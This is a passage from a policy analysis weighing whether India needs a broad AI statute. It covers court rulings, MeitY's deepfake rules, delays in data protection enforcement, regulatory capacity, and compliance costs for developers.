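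Some supposed gaps in existing law are disagreements about policy. In July the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. It found, at a preliminary stage, that the Copyright Act's fair-dealing exception covered the storage of ANI's work for training. A government committee had suggested that AI companies should have access to published work but pay for it. The court could apply the existing law to the question, even if the committee would prefer a different rule.

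MeitY could narrow this dispute by publishing the legal review that Mohanty and Sahu asked for in 2024. The review would take real cases, such as the widow's, and record which law applied to each, who could enforce it and whether the victim got a remedy. Cases with no remedy in any sector would support a horizontal law. If most failures were in one or two sectors, new rules for those sectors would be enough. On the present evidence, the gaps in liability and in the state's own use of AI look genuine, while those in the deepfake rules look mostly fixable.

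### Could regulators enforce either model?

India's data protection law is the clearest example of how slowly a new statute can take effect. Parliament passed it in August 2023, but the government issued the rules needed to run it only in November 2025 (Nadkarni 2025, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). Full implementation comes in 2027, according to another Nadkarni piece in the same series. If an AI law took as long, a bill passed in 2027 would be fully in force in about 2031, when today's AI systems would be long out of date.

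The government has also been slow to write policy papers. The committee on AI and copyright finished its first paper in December 2025 and promised the second within two months, but had still not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Drafting quickly, however, risks errors. Sixteen days after publishing the deepfake rules, MeitY issued *Corrigenda* (2026) to correct a reference to the criminal codes. The error was small, but a comprehensive AI law would create many more chances for such mistakes.

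Existing law is still not easy to enforce. This summer MeitY sent Meta a notice over paid advertisements on its platforms that contained child sexual abuse material. Nadkarni reported later research that found AI-generated abusive advertisements still appearing after the first investigation. Such material is clearly illegal, so the difficulty was finding it and making a very large company stop it. Another statute would not help much unless it brought investigators, money or bigger penalties.

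Voluntary commitments have a mixed record too. Tech Policy Press' *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work* cites a 2024 assessment of AI companies' pledges to the White House, which found that the companies had adopted more safety testing and watermarking but had done badly on consumer protection and the use of personal data without consent. They seem to have kept the promises that suited their engineers and required little sacrifice.

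Supporters of a statute can fairly answer that regulatory capacity comes partly from law. Parliament can create posts, give a body power to demand documents and let several regulators share one team of technical experts. It could also give the AI Safety Institute legal powers without setting up an authority for the whole economy.

Better evidence will soon come from two regulators. TRAI's experience with its draft rules for telecoms will show whether a sector regulator can judge the risk assessments it asks for, and the data protection board's first full year will show how a new body copes with complaints from the whole economy. Useful figures would include how many staff can test a model, how many cases each body closes and how long a case takes. Until then, the data protection delay is a good argument against a large new authority, but a much weaker one against a short law that gives existing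 bodies a few extra powers.

### What would a broad law cost developers?

This is the disagreement with the least evidence. The European estimate that Mohanty and Sahu cited is weak evidence about a developer in Bengaluru, who pays different wages and might face a different law.

The cost would depend heavily on which uses Parliament classed as high-risk. Under European-style tiers, a start-up selling software that summarises meetings would have almost nothing to do, while one selling software that ranks job applicants would have to document and test the system, keep records and probably pay a lawyer. Much of that work is the same whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand, so it would burden small firms more. Jain and Tiwari credit South Korea's law with taking account of smaller companies. An Indian law could do the same, though an exemption for small firms would also exempt some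 harmful products. Indian developers who sell high-risk systems in Europe already have to prepare for the European rules, so they would have less new work if India's rules were similar.

Existing law also creates problems that the case for a light-touch approach tends to leave out. The deepfake rules took effect ten days after they were published. Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) expresses doubt that companies can comply with the three-hour limit, and raises concerns about due process and free expression. Three hours gives a platform little time to question whether an order is lawful. According to Nadkarni, when MeitY sent WhatsApp notices about a planned username feature, some observers asked whether the ministry was in effect using safe harbour to approve products before launch. A company that sells the same fraud-detection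 model to banks and phone companies may also have to satisfy two regulators that use different forms. A statute with fixed procedures might reduce these problems if it replaced some of the present rules rather than just adding to them.

The government could settle much of this disagreement by publishing a cost estimate with any draft bill, with separate figures for small developers, large developers and companies that only buy AI systems. It could start by asking Indian firms that already sell in Europe what they have spent. It should compare the bill's costs with those of the rules companies face now, including TRAI's draft and the amended IT Rules, because having no AI rules is no longer an option in India.
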